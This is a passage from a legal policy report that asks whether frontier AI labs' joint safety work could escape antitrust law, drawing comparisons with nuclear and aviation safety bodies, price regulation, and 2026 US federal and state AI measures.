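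Otter Tail argued that it was immune from antitrust law because the Federal Power Commission could order it to connect its lines to a town's system, and had done so for one of the towns. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973). Congress had considered requiring utilities to carry power for anyone who reasonably asked, but had chosen to rely mainly on voluntary arrangements. The Commission had not required Otter Tail's refusals, which were business decisions. The dissenting justices would have left such decisions to the Commission because they thought ordinary antitrust principles were poorly suited to a regulated natural monopoly.

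The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981) was closer to the position of a safety body, because it was trying to carry out a public plan. Congress had created a system of local planning bodies to discourage unnecessary spending on hospitals. The one in Kansas City, a private non-profit with federal funding, decided the area had too many hospital beds and announced that it would not approve more. A new hospital went ahead without asking for its approval. Blue Cross, a health insurer, then refused to accept the hospital into its network, so it reimbursed customers who went there for only 80% of the cost of their care.

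Blue Cross said it was helping to put the plan into effect. The Court accepted that Blue Cross might have had the highest motives, but unanimously denied it immunity. The planning body could only advise and had no regulatory authority over hospitals or doctors. No regulator had required or approved the refusal, and the planning statute could work without immunity.

A firm that voluntarily follows an official recommendation is therefore in a much weaker position than one that follows an order.

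### What a savings clause changes

A savings clause can rule out implied immunity even where regulation is extensive. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, to let rivals use its network. A law firm that was a customer of one rival, AT&T, alleged that Verizon was handling rivals' orders badly to discourage customers from switching.

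The Court thought the Act's detailed enforcement scheme might otherwise have been a good candidate for implied immunity, but the savings clause ruled that out. It also held that the clause created no new antitrust claims. The law firm still had to show that Verizon had broken existing antitrust law, and it failed to do so because that law seldom requires a company to help its rivals.

*Trinko* also reasoned that when a regulator is already preventing and correcting harm to competition, an antitrust suit is likely to add little, and courts should weigh that small benefit against the harm that mistaken rulings could do. Federal and state regulators had investigated Verizon's conduct, which led it to pay $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to its competitors. This reasoning gives a court grounds for not extending antitrust liability, but it does not confer immunity. It is also weaker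 under Section 1, since *Trinko* concerned one company's refusal to help its rivals, and the Court regarded collusion between competitors as far more serious.

A savings clause that names antitrust law prevents implied immunity, but a general clause may not. The securities statutes preserve "any and all" other rights and remedies without mentioning antitrust law. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Credit Suisse*, thought these words plainly covered antitrust suits and the investors' case should go ahead. The majority disagreed because the Court had already found immunity in *Gordon* and *NASD* despite the same words.

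### Informal approval from officials

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot grant immunity simply by knowing about an agreement and tolerating it. Large oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners in the mid-1930s to stop it from driving down prices. They argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them as part of the government's economic recovery programme. The Court upheld the companies' criminal convictions. Congress had specified how to obtain immunity under that programme, and the companies had not followed that procedure.

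The SEC's silence was enough in *NASD* because Congress had given the SEC the final decision on whether to tolerate the mutual funds' restrictions, and staying silent was a way of exercising that power. The officials in *Socony-Vacuum* had not approved the oil purchases under any such power. Companies that rely on an official's encouragement therefore need to identify a statute that lets the official approve their agreement.

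### Immunity under a state programme

Separate rules apply when a state, rather than the federal government, restricts competition. The Sherman Act does not prevent a state from replacing competition with its own regulation, and private firms that take part can share the state's immunity. The Supreme Court set two requirements for sharing that immunity in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition, and it must actively supervise the firms' conduct.

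California required wine producers to file price schedules and barred wholesalers from selling below those prices. The policy was clear, but producers chose the prices and no official reviewed whether they were reasonable. The scheme therefore failed the second requirement, as Oregon's peer review system did eight years later in *Patrick v. Burget*.

A state board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates can be exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The Court held this in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the licensing board's eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained that others were offering cheaper teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters telling people to stop. As in *Patrick*, the supervisor must review the merits of decisions and be able to reject them. The supervisor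 must also not be an active participant in the market.

The NRC and the FAA are federal agencies, so working with them does not bring a firm under these rules. A nuclear operator or airline would have to rely on implied immunity instead.

### Do the nuclear and aviation regulators create immunity?

No court appears to have decided whether INPO, CAST or ASIAS has implied immunity. The table applies the four considerations to their work.

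| Consideration | Nuclear: INPO | Aviation: CAST and ASIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Power to supervise the conduct | Partial. The NRC regulates plant safety but does not run INPO | Partial. The FAA regulates airline safety and helps to lead or govern both programmes |
| Use of that power | Limited. The NRC observes and cooperates, and much of INPO's work goes beyond NRC rules | Stronger. FAA officials take part regularly, but airlines' commitments remain voluntary |
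| Risk of conflicting demands | Low, unless a suit challenged something the NRC had required | Low for most suits, higher if a court banned a measure that the FAA wanted |
| Conduct at the centre of the regulated field | Yes for hazards and training, no for pay or prices | Yes for hazards and equipment, no for fares |

The savings clause almost certainly keeps nuclear operators subject to antitrust law. It names the Sherman Act, so it resembles the clause in *Trinko* more than the general wording in the securities statutes. Even without it, the pay surveys at issue in the Maryland lawsuit would be unlikely to qualify for immunity, because wages are not part of nuclear safety regulation.

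Airlines have a somewhat better argument for implied immunity, because the U.S. Supreme Court cited two airline cases as examples of it in *NASD*. But both cases depended on the powers of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines as businesses until Congress abolished it in the 1980s. The FAA's work on safety is a much weaker basis for immunity from a claim about fares. Congress has also provided an express procedure for exempting some international airline agreements, which makes it harder to argue that it implicitly exempted others.

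Some safety cooperation needs no immunity because the regulator requires it. An airline that installs equipment under an FAA order is obeying the law and has made no agreement with its rivals. Antitrust risk arises when companies agree to do more than the regulator requires, and the safety bodies exist largely to help them do so.

The regulator's presence in these bodies is therefore better understood as evidence of their purpose. Minutes of a meeting with FAA officials can show that airlines met to discuss landing accidents, which makes it harder for a plaintiff to suggest that they were really discussing fares. Under the rule of reason, a good purpose doesn't make a harmful agreement lawful, but it can help a court predict the agreement's effects.

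The Exchange in *Silver* could rely on the aims of the 1934 Act because that Act required it to regulate its members. INPO, CAST and ASIAS are voluntary, so the case helps them less. The argument in *Trinko* about existing regulation also helps them less than it helped Verizon, because the NRC and FAA mainly look for danger rather than harm to competition.

The evidence is also weaker when a safety body penalises someone. If INPO withdrew a plant's accreditation, the NRC's general support for INPO would not show that this decision was justified. *Silver* suggests that a body in this position should give notice, reasons and a chance to reply. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a lack of fair procedures does not by itself make an expulsion unlawful. Even so, a record of a fair hearing would help the body show that it acted because of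 a hazard and not to weaken a competitor.

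## Does frontier AI have a regulator that could displace antitrust law?

No American agency has statutory power over safety cooperation between frontier AI labs, so the labs have no regulator that could displace antitrust law. The federal government has intervened in frontier AI several times since June 2026, and one intervention took two models off the market. But it has relied on voluntary arrangements and on powers that Congress granted for other purposes. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, but none appears to authorise rivals to act together.

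### Federal measures since June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which deals mainly with cybersecurity. It directs agencies to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

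All of this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Rivals could cooperate there with officials present, but they don't have to join. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and agencies must carry this one out consistently with existing law, including the Sherman Act.

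On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the meeting led to a voluntary framework, which the government has kept private. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that such a framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

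The export controls of mid-June were compulsory. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic refused, arguing that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing them, and the administration then restricted exports of both models. Anthropic could not block only foreign users and foreign employees, so it removed public access everywhere (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

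A legal technology company sued the government over the controls, and four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain the legal basis for them. On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, but reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations vetted by the White House. It had not planned to do this, but agreed when the White House asked.

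On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

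Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories left open whether to turn the accord's steps into law later.

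Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it the task of coordinating the federal government's work on AI (full statement in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it with three other officials, including FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its charter calls for recommendations on strengthening the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities.

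The Force adopted that charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that runs until about 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. It did assign Clayton to help run a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for labs to report incidents to the government. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, but those standards were still unfinished.

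### Power to supervise the conduct

The labs fail the first *Credit Suisse* consideration. No federal agency can regulate what labs tell each other about dangerous models, or what safety standards they agree on, in the way that the SEC could regulate the banks' share sales. CAISI's tests are voluntary. Several agencies do have compulsory powers over the labs, but for other purposes:

- The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. It could sue a lab that lied to customers about its safety testing. That power does not let it exempt a common release test from antitrust law, which the FTC itself enforces.
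- The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model. This determines who may receive the technology, and leaves American labs' agreements with each other to antitrust law.
- The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. Its tasks include organising criminal and civil enforcement, avoiding clashes between investigations and advising on legislation, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. They do not include approving cooperation between competitors.

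*Otter Tail* shows that these general powers are not enough to displace antitrust law. The utility lost even though its regulator had some power over its connections with towns. Commerce's power to stop an export is even further removed from an agreement between labs to share incident records.

An export order could still produce the same result as a joint delay. If Commerce restricted three labs' models for three months, each lab would be obeying the government and would need no antitrust immunity. But the order would not protect the labs if they agreed among themselves to extend the delay by another three months.

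Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton compared the administration's approach to AI with the early days of aviation, when, he said, the government promoted the industry and its safety together. The FAA has statutory power to certify and ground aircraft, but even that gives airlines only a weak argument for implied immunity from antitrust law. The Force coordinates agencies and makes recommendations, so it gives the labs a weaker one.

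### Use of that power

The government has used its powers over individual labs but has not supervised cooperation between them. Unlike the SEC's detailed rules for the banks, the June controls applied to one company's models and lasted about two weeks. Officials first demanded that Anthropic guarantee that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible, then dropped the controls after negotiation. A court would struggle to find settled rules in this episode that an antitrust suit could disrupt.

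The episode did lead to some cooperation. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing shared standards for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If Commerce did not order that work, the four companies must rely on ordinary antitrust law. They are probably on safe legal ground as long as the standard only helps them describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The legal risk would grow if they agreed to withdraw any model with a jailbreak rated above a certain severity, because the standard would then work like a common release test.

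The accord gives the labs their best argument on this point. The President signed a document in which competitors promised to meet and set safety standards, and a federal working group now follows up on it. The labs could compare this with the SEC's long acceptance of the mutual funds' restrictions in *NASD*. But no statute gives the President or the Force power over AI safety standards like the SEC's power over those restrictions, so the labs are closer to the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

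OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-5.6 raises no such problem, because a lab that limits its own release at the government's request has not agreed to anything with a rival. If the White House asked several labs to hold back their models and they agreed on the details with each other, that agreement would need its own legal protection. *National Gerimedical* suggests that carrying out an official recommendation would not protect the labs.

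The labs also cannot claim that the administration has quietly accepted coordinated delays. According to the headline and summary of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the labs asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, and the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to dig a "moat" against competitors.

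### Conduct at the centre of the regulated field

This consideration is also unfavourable, except partly for cybersecurity. Congress has not created a regulated field of frontier AI safety, and the executive order covers only part of what such a field would include.

The clearinghouse comes closest, because its purpose is to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Labs that exchanged warnings through it would be using it as intended under the order. The nerve-agent jailbreak in the first test case would be harder to bring under the order, because the order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities. The accord mentions chemical threats but does not regulate anyone.

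Limits on development are even further from anything the government supervises. The second step of Amodei's September proposal could limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight. None of the federal measures since June sets such limits. Clayton, who leads the Force, has also rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, so a joint delay would conflict with that policy.

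### Risk of conflicting demands

The risk of conflict with antitrust law is low because no federal rule requires labs to cooperate with each other. A lab can comply with the executive order by doing nothing, and it can hire an auditor under the accord without consulting a rival. Reporting an incident to the government is not an agreement between competitors.

The labs could argue, as the banks did, that fear of treble damages will discourage useful conversations. A call about a jailbreak might turn to when the affected model will launch, and a jury might later misread that conversation. The argument has some merit, but no regulator has drawn a fine line between permitted and forbidden conversations for the labs, as the SEC had for the banks. A court that gave the labs immunity would also remove antitrust suits without the other protections that securities law offered investors. Ferguson's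 seat on the Force may lead it to discuss competition, but doesn't legally require it to take competition into account.

This could change if the national standards that Michael is preparing became binding and required labs to warn each other. A lab might then face a real conflict between a duty to share warnings and an antitrust suit for sharing them. Such a requirement would probably take an act of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democratic co-author of the main House bill on frontier AI was still reworking it on 1 December.

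### Could a state supply the immunity?

Safety duties alone meet neither of the requirements for state immunity, a clear policy of restricting competition and active supervision.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Each framework must explain how the developer takes account of industry-consensus best practices. The labs could argue that California therefore expects them to reach a consensus, which would be hard to do without talking to each other.

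That argument is unlikely to succeed. The law requires each company to describe its own practices, but it doesn't express a policy of replacing competition with agreements between labs. It also doesn't require an official to review joint standards and reject those that harm competition. Oregon went further by requiring hospitals to carry out peer review, but that requirement did not protect the doctors in *Patrick*.

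New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot protect anyone yet. It imposes similar duties on developers and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That office may come to resemble a sector regulator more closely than any federal body does, but its job will be to check how each developer meets its own obligations. Illinois's SB 315 is also a safety law for frontier developers, and it does not appear to authorise joint restraints or let a state official approve them.

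SB 813, a California proposal, came closer to the structure the labs would need. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models as meeting safety standards. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage, but not from antitrust claims. Licensing a private certifier is also different from reviewing each of its decisions. If a certifier funded by large labs had refused to approve a smaller rival's model, *Patrick* would have required a state official with the power to examine and overturn that refusal.

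A state could write a law that met both requirements, for example by authorising a common release test and having an official approve the test's contents and hear appeals. Congress might override such a law, however. The draft bill that two House members released in June would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, which would also have removed any immunity that depended on them.

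## Do frontier AI labs compete over safety more than utilities and airlines do?

Frontier AI labs compete over safety more than electric utilities do, and probably more than airlines do. Labs market their safety to customers, and time spent on safety work affects when a lab can release its next model. This rivalry matters under Section 1 because an agreement between competitors can harm competition only where competition exists.

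The second of the three conditions combines two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that when a regulator sets prices, there is little competition for an agreement between firms to harm. The other is that when no customer chooses a supplier for its safety record, firms give up no advantage by improving safety together. Airlines now set their own fares, so only the claim about customers could explain why nobody sues CAST.

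That claim is also weaker for airlines than for utilities. Electricity from a safe reactor is identical to electricity from a dangerous one, but passengers can avoid an airline they consider unsafe, as Hausman (2013) points out in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*. Airlines still seldom advertise their accident records, probably because reminding people of crashes would put some off flying altogether.

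### What price regulation does to an antitrust claim

Until the late 1990s, most American nuclear plants belonged to utilities with local monopolies. Under cost-of-service regulation, state commissions set prices that let these utilities cover their running costs and earn a fair return on their investment. If a utility spent $100 million on a safer cooling system and the commission allowed a 10% return, customers would pay $10 million for that return in the first year, plus the system's running costs and part of the original $100 million.

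This makes an antitrust suit over safety cooperation seem unlikely to succeed. A utility in Ohio does not compete for households in Georgia, so warning the Georgia utility about a faulty valve takes nothing from customers in either state. Each utility can also expect to recover most of what it spends on safety, so it has less reason to save money by ignoring a shared standard. Recovery was not automatic, though, because most commissions built in some incentive to keep costs down.

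Customers can still lose money when prices are regulated. If ten utilities agreed to buy a needlessly expensive safety system, each could pass the cost on to its customers. The filed-rate doctrine would make it hard for those customers to recover the money.

The doctrine entered antitrust law with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Keogh v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway Company* (1922). Keogh made packing material in St Paul, Minnesota. Eight railways agreed through a committee to charge uniform, higher freight rates. They filed the rates with their federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which approved them after hearings in which Keogh took part. Keogh sued for the difference between the new rates and the old ones.

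The Court accepted that the railways' agreement might be illegal but refused him damages, for four reasons:

- Railway law already compensated customers for unreasonable or discriminatory rates. Congress was unlikely to have intended a further remedy for rates that the Commission had found lawful.
- A railway had to charge everyone the filed rate. Paying damages to Keogh would have worked like a rebate and favoured him over competing shippers.
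- Keogh would have had to prove that a lower rate would also have been lawful. That question belonged to the Commission, which had no procedure for judging a hypothetical rate.
- Nobody could say whether he would have kept the benefit of a lower rate. His competitors would have paid less too, and the savings might have gone to their customers.

The government could still prosecute the railways or ask a court to stop them. *The Keogh or 'Filed-Rate' Doctrine* therefore describes the rule as a bar on private damages, not an exemption for any conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court reconsidered the rule in *Square D v. Niagara Frontier Tariff Bureau* (1986) and kept it.

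The doctrine protects prices filed with a regulator, so it gives a safety body little protection in other disputes. It would not stop a pump manufacturer from suing over an agreement to boycott its pumps. It also offers no obvious defense against the nuclear workers' claims in Maryland, since no tariff sets an engineer's pay.

AI labs have neither form of protection. They set their own prices for subscriptions and model access, and change them without anyone's approval. If a common release test raised prices, customers could claim three times the overcharge.

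### What happened when price regulation ended

Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978. CAST and ASIAS both began well after that, when airlines were already competing on price, so price regulation cannot explain their record.

Nuclear power provides a closer test, because about half of the country's reactors lost price regulation while INPO continued to cover all of them. When some states opened electricity generation to competition, utilities sold these reactors or transferred them to unregulated companies, and the new owners sold power at market prices. Critics feared that they would cut safety spending to increase profits.

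Hausman studied 103 reactors, comparing the change in safety at those that left price regulation with the change over the same years at those that stayed under it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between reactors and trends that affected all of them. It is valid only if the sales were unrelated to safety. Hausman thought this reasonable because state legislation largely determined which plants were sold, and the two groups had similar safety records beforehand.

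| Type of event | Change after the sale | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Formal enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |

The second column adjusts for the reactors running more of the time after the sale, which gave them more chances to have an accident. Workers' total radiation exposure also fell by an estimated 25%. But accidents are rare and the estimates are imprecise. Without the adjustment for output, increases of about 6% in malfunctions and enforcement actions were within the margin of error.

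Hausman argues that a competitive market makes shutdowns expensive for the owner. A nuclear plant cost about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 4.1 cents for a fossil-fuel steam plant, so an owner selling at market prices lost a large profit whenever the reactor stopped. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for the replacement power. The new owners therefore had more reason to prevent the faults that cause both shutdowns and accidents.

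Later work weakens the evidence for an improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems in the earlier study's methods and data and finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect is not statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The most cautious reading of the two studies is that ending price regulation did not make routine safety noticeably worse.

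Neither study measures the risk of a catastrophe. In a summary of her article, Hausman (2014) also warns that the nuclear result depends on a strong regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. No regulator has that general power over AI labs, so the result gives little reason to expect competition to make them careful.

Competition can also make an owner reluctant to shut down a reactor when it should be shut down. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, noted that wholesale power in Texas had reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, when average prices in most American markets were $50 to $60. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would have earned $3 million an hour, so an owner with doubts about a valve would have had a strong reason to put off checking it until prices fell.

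The sales also made some of the industry's information more sensitive. The market price can rise when a large reactor shuts down for repairs, so advance notice of a competitor's shutdown is commercially valuable, while a report on why a valve failed is not. INPO has continued to circulate lessons about failures without facing a major antitrust suit over them, which suggests that the kind of information companies share protects them from such suits better than price regulation does.

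### Shared fate and shared liability

An accident at one plant threatens all of INPO's members, so they also have a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on how regulators set prices. After Three Mile Island, Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other nuclear executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

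Taylor and Wolak explain that the nuclear industry is vulnerable because a frightened public can get its electricity from other sources. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster, although the accident happened in Japan.

This gives operators a reason to pressure each other. In the 1980s, managers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant repeatedly failed to correct problems INPO had found. INPO formed an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push the top managers into early retirement. Other utilities could not take Philadelphia Electric's customers, so they had little to gain from its troubles, but an accident at the plant could have done them great harm.

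The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, gives operators a direct financial stake in each other's safety. It requires each operator to buy the most cover that private insurers offer, which was $375 million in 2010. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators pay into a joint pool. In 2010, contributions were capped at about $112 million per reactor for each accident, or roughly $11.6 billion from the country's 104 reactors. The shared stake had grown considerably since 1987, when *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell) put the total that the Act required at about $660 million.

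The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. But the Price-Anderson Act limits what operators owe after a catastrophe, so they do not bear its full cost. Hausman gives this as a reason strict safety regulation remains necessary.

Shared liability gives the operators an obvious reason, unrelated to raising prices, to exchange warnings. That makes a plaintiff's case less plausible, but it does not make an agreement lawful.

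AI labs are only partly exposed to each other's accidents. A disaster caused by one lab's model could lead Congress to restrict them all. A mild example came in June 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new models around the time of the export controls on Anthropic's. But no law makes one lab pay for damage caused by another's model, and customers who lose confidence in one lab can switch to a competitor. An accident short of a disaster might therefore benefit the other labs.

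Some investors in frontier AI labs also develop AI models themselves. The newsletter AI Central reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. These stakes give Microsoft and Amazon a reason to want a competitor's model to be safe, but also a reason to compete less hard against it, so the stakes could count against the labs in an antitrust case.

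### The smog case

Firms that face the same threat may also cooperate to resist safety measures. The federal government had encouraged American carmakers to work together on reducing exhaust fumes. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hold back pollution controls since as early as 1953 (Time, *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*).

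In 1955 American carmakers agreed to license their pollution-control patents to each other. This spread inventions through the industry, but a company that invented a better device could not keep it from its competitors and so had less to gain from inventing one. The government's complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), alleged a conspiracy under Section 1 of the Sherman Act to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents from outsiders.

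The parties settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that the defendants accept without admitting liability. States and cities tried to block it because they wanted a judgment or an admission they could use in their own suits for treble damages. The court refused, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decree in March 1970.

The original decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on emission and safety standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's later, more permissive *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) expressly allowed lawful joint research on pollution controls but still prohibited any agreement "to delay installation" of them or to restrain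 a company's choice of installation date. A company also had to give the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about its research.

The case does not prove that the carmakers delayed anything. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, and there was no trial. In the private litigation that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The decree bound only the companies that signed it and set no precedent for other industries.

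The case does show what the government objected to in an industry's joint work on safety. The government sued even though officials had encouraged the industry to cooperate, and the 1982 terms distinguish joint research from joint decisions about timing. AI labs could apply the same distinction by studying a hazard together while each decides independently when to release its models.

Labs that agreed with one another to delay a product they considered dangerous would have a moral advantage over the carmakers, whom the Justice Department accused of delaying a safety device. Enforcers might consider that when deciding whether to sue, but after *Professional Engineers* it would not give the labs a defence in court.

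### How AI labs compete over safety

AI labs promote their products as safe. Felstead quotes Anthropic's purpose of building "systems that people can rely on" and a similar promise from Microsoft that its AI will be worthy of trust. These statements suggest that the companies expect some customers to care about safety, but they don't show how many contracts a good safety record wins. Felstead thinks commercial pressure may push labs towards speed rather than safety.

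In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the findings. INPO, by contrast, showed chief executives in private, at its annual meetings, how their plants ranked against each other. One of them called this "management by embarrassment", according to Taylor and Wolak. The executives competed for their peers' respect rather than for customers. Buyers can use published results to compare the labs, which makes safety more of a competitive matter, but publication also helps the labs on the publicity factor in *Todd*.

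Labs compete more clearly over release dates. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its latest models from several months to days, under pressure to release them quickly. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Even if that is true, release dates and safety are difficult to separate, because each extra week of testing gives competitors another week in which to launch first.

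Restricting access to a model may serve both safety and business. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to AI Central, an analysis in the online publication ProMarket argued that the arrangement might violate Section 1. The analysis also noted that AI companies had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting access. A court would want to know whether Anthropic chose the recipients because of the danger, or whether the restriction mainly gave them an advantage.

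The labs' own safety policies provide the most direct evidence, because some of their commitments depend on what competitors do:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).
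- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The version published in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead considers a decision to stop competing lawful if OpenAI makes it alone. Assistance would probably require the other lab's consent, and the arrangement could then become an agreement to restrict output.

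An electric utility has little reason to relax its maintenance when a utility in another state does, but a lab may have reason to follow a less cautious rival if it would otherwise lose customers, investors or researchers. These policies are evidence that the labs themselves see safety as a competitive disadvantage, though they don't show how often this has changed a decision.

Publishing a conditional policy is not an agreement, but a plaintiff might compare it with the advance fare announcements in the Justice Department's 1992 case against the airlines. The comparison is weak if a lab publishes its policy to inform customers and officials and then applies it independently, but stronger if executives discuss with competitors how long each would pause.

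### Which kinds of cooperation does this make riskier?

Competition over safety adds little antitrust risk to sharing a threat report. A lab that warns a competitor about a jailbreak gives up a possible selling point, but it also helps the competitor improve its product, which is hard to call harm to customers. The risk would be greater if the labs agreed to hide the flaw from customers after fixing it, so that nobody could compare how often their models fail.

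The pooled incident record becomes somewhat riskier because an entry about a failed safety test may reveal that a competitor's launch will be late, just as a repair schedule can reveal that a reactor will be offline. A lab that learns this could delay its own launch or keep its prices higher in the meantime. Holding back entries about a model until after its launch would remove much of the problem.

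A common release test could become the most testing that any lab does. Suppose one lab would have spent six weeks testing for biological risks because its customers value caution. If all the labs agree that two weeks is enough, that lab may stop at two, and customers lose the safer product that competition would have produced. The Justice Department made a similar complaint about the carmakers. The labs could reduce this risk by treating the test as a minimum and leaving each lab free to test for longer, to refuse a release on its own judgment and to advertise better results.

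The joint delay remains the riskiest of the four, and competition over release dates makes it easier to attack. A plaintiff could point to the labs' planned launches and to customers who had to wait or pay more for an older model. Anthropic's policy of pausing only if it has a significant lead also creates a temptation to ask competitors about their progress. It can estimate its lead from released models and public statements, but competitors' answers would disclose future products and could become evidence of an agreement to delay.

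## What does statutory confidentiality protect, and what do AI labs have in its place?

Confidentiality statutes keep safety records away from people who might use them against the firm that wrote them. They don't exempt the firm's agreements with competitors from antitrust law. Frontier AI labs have some of this confidentiality, mainly from contracts and exceptions to public-records laws, but apparently no statute would keep an ordinary AI incident report out of a lawsuit.

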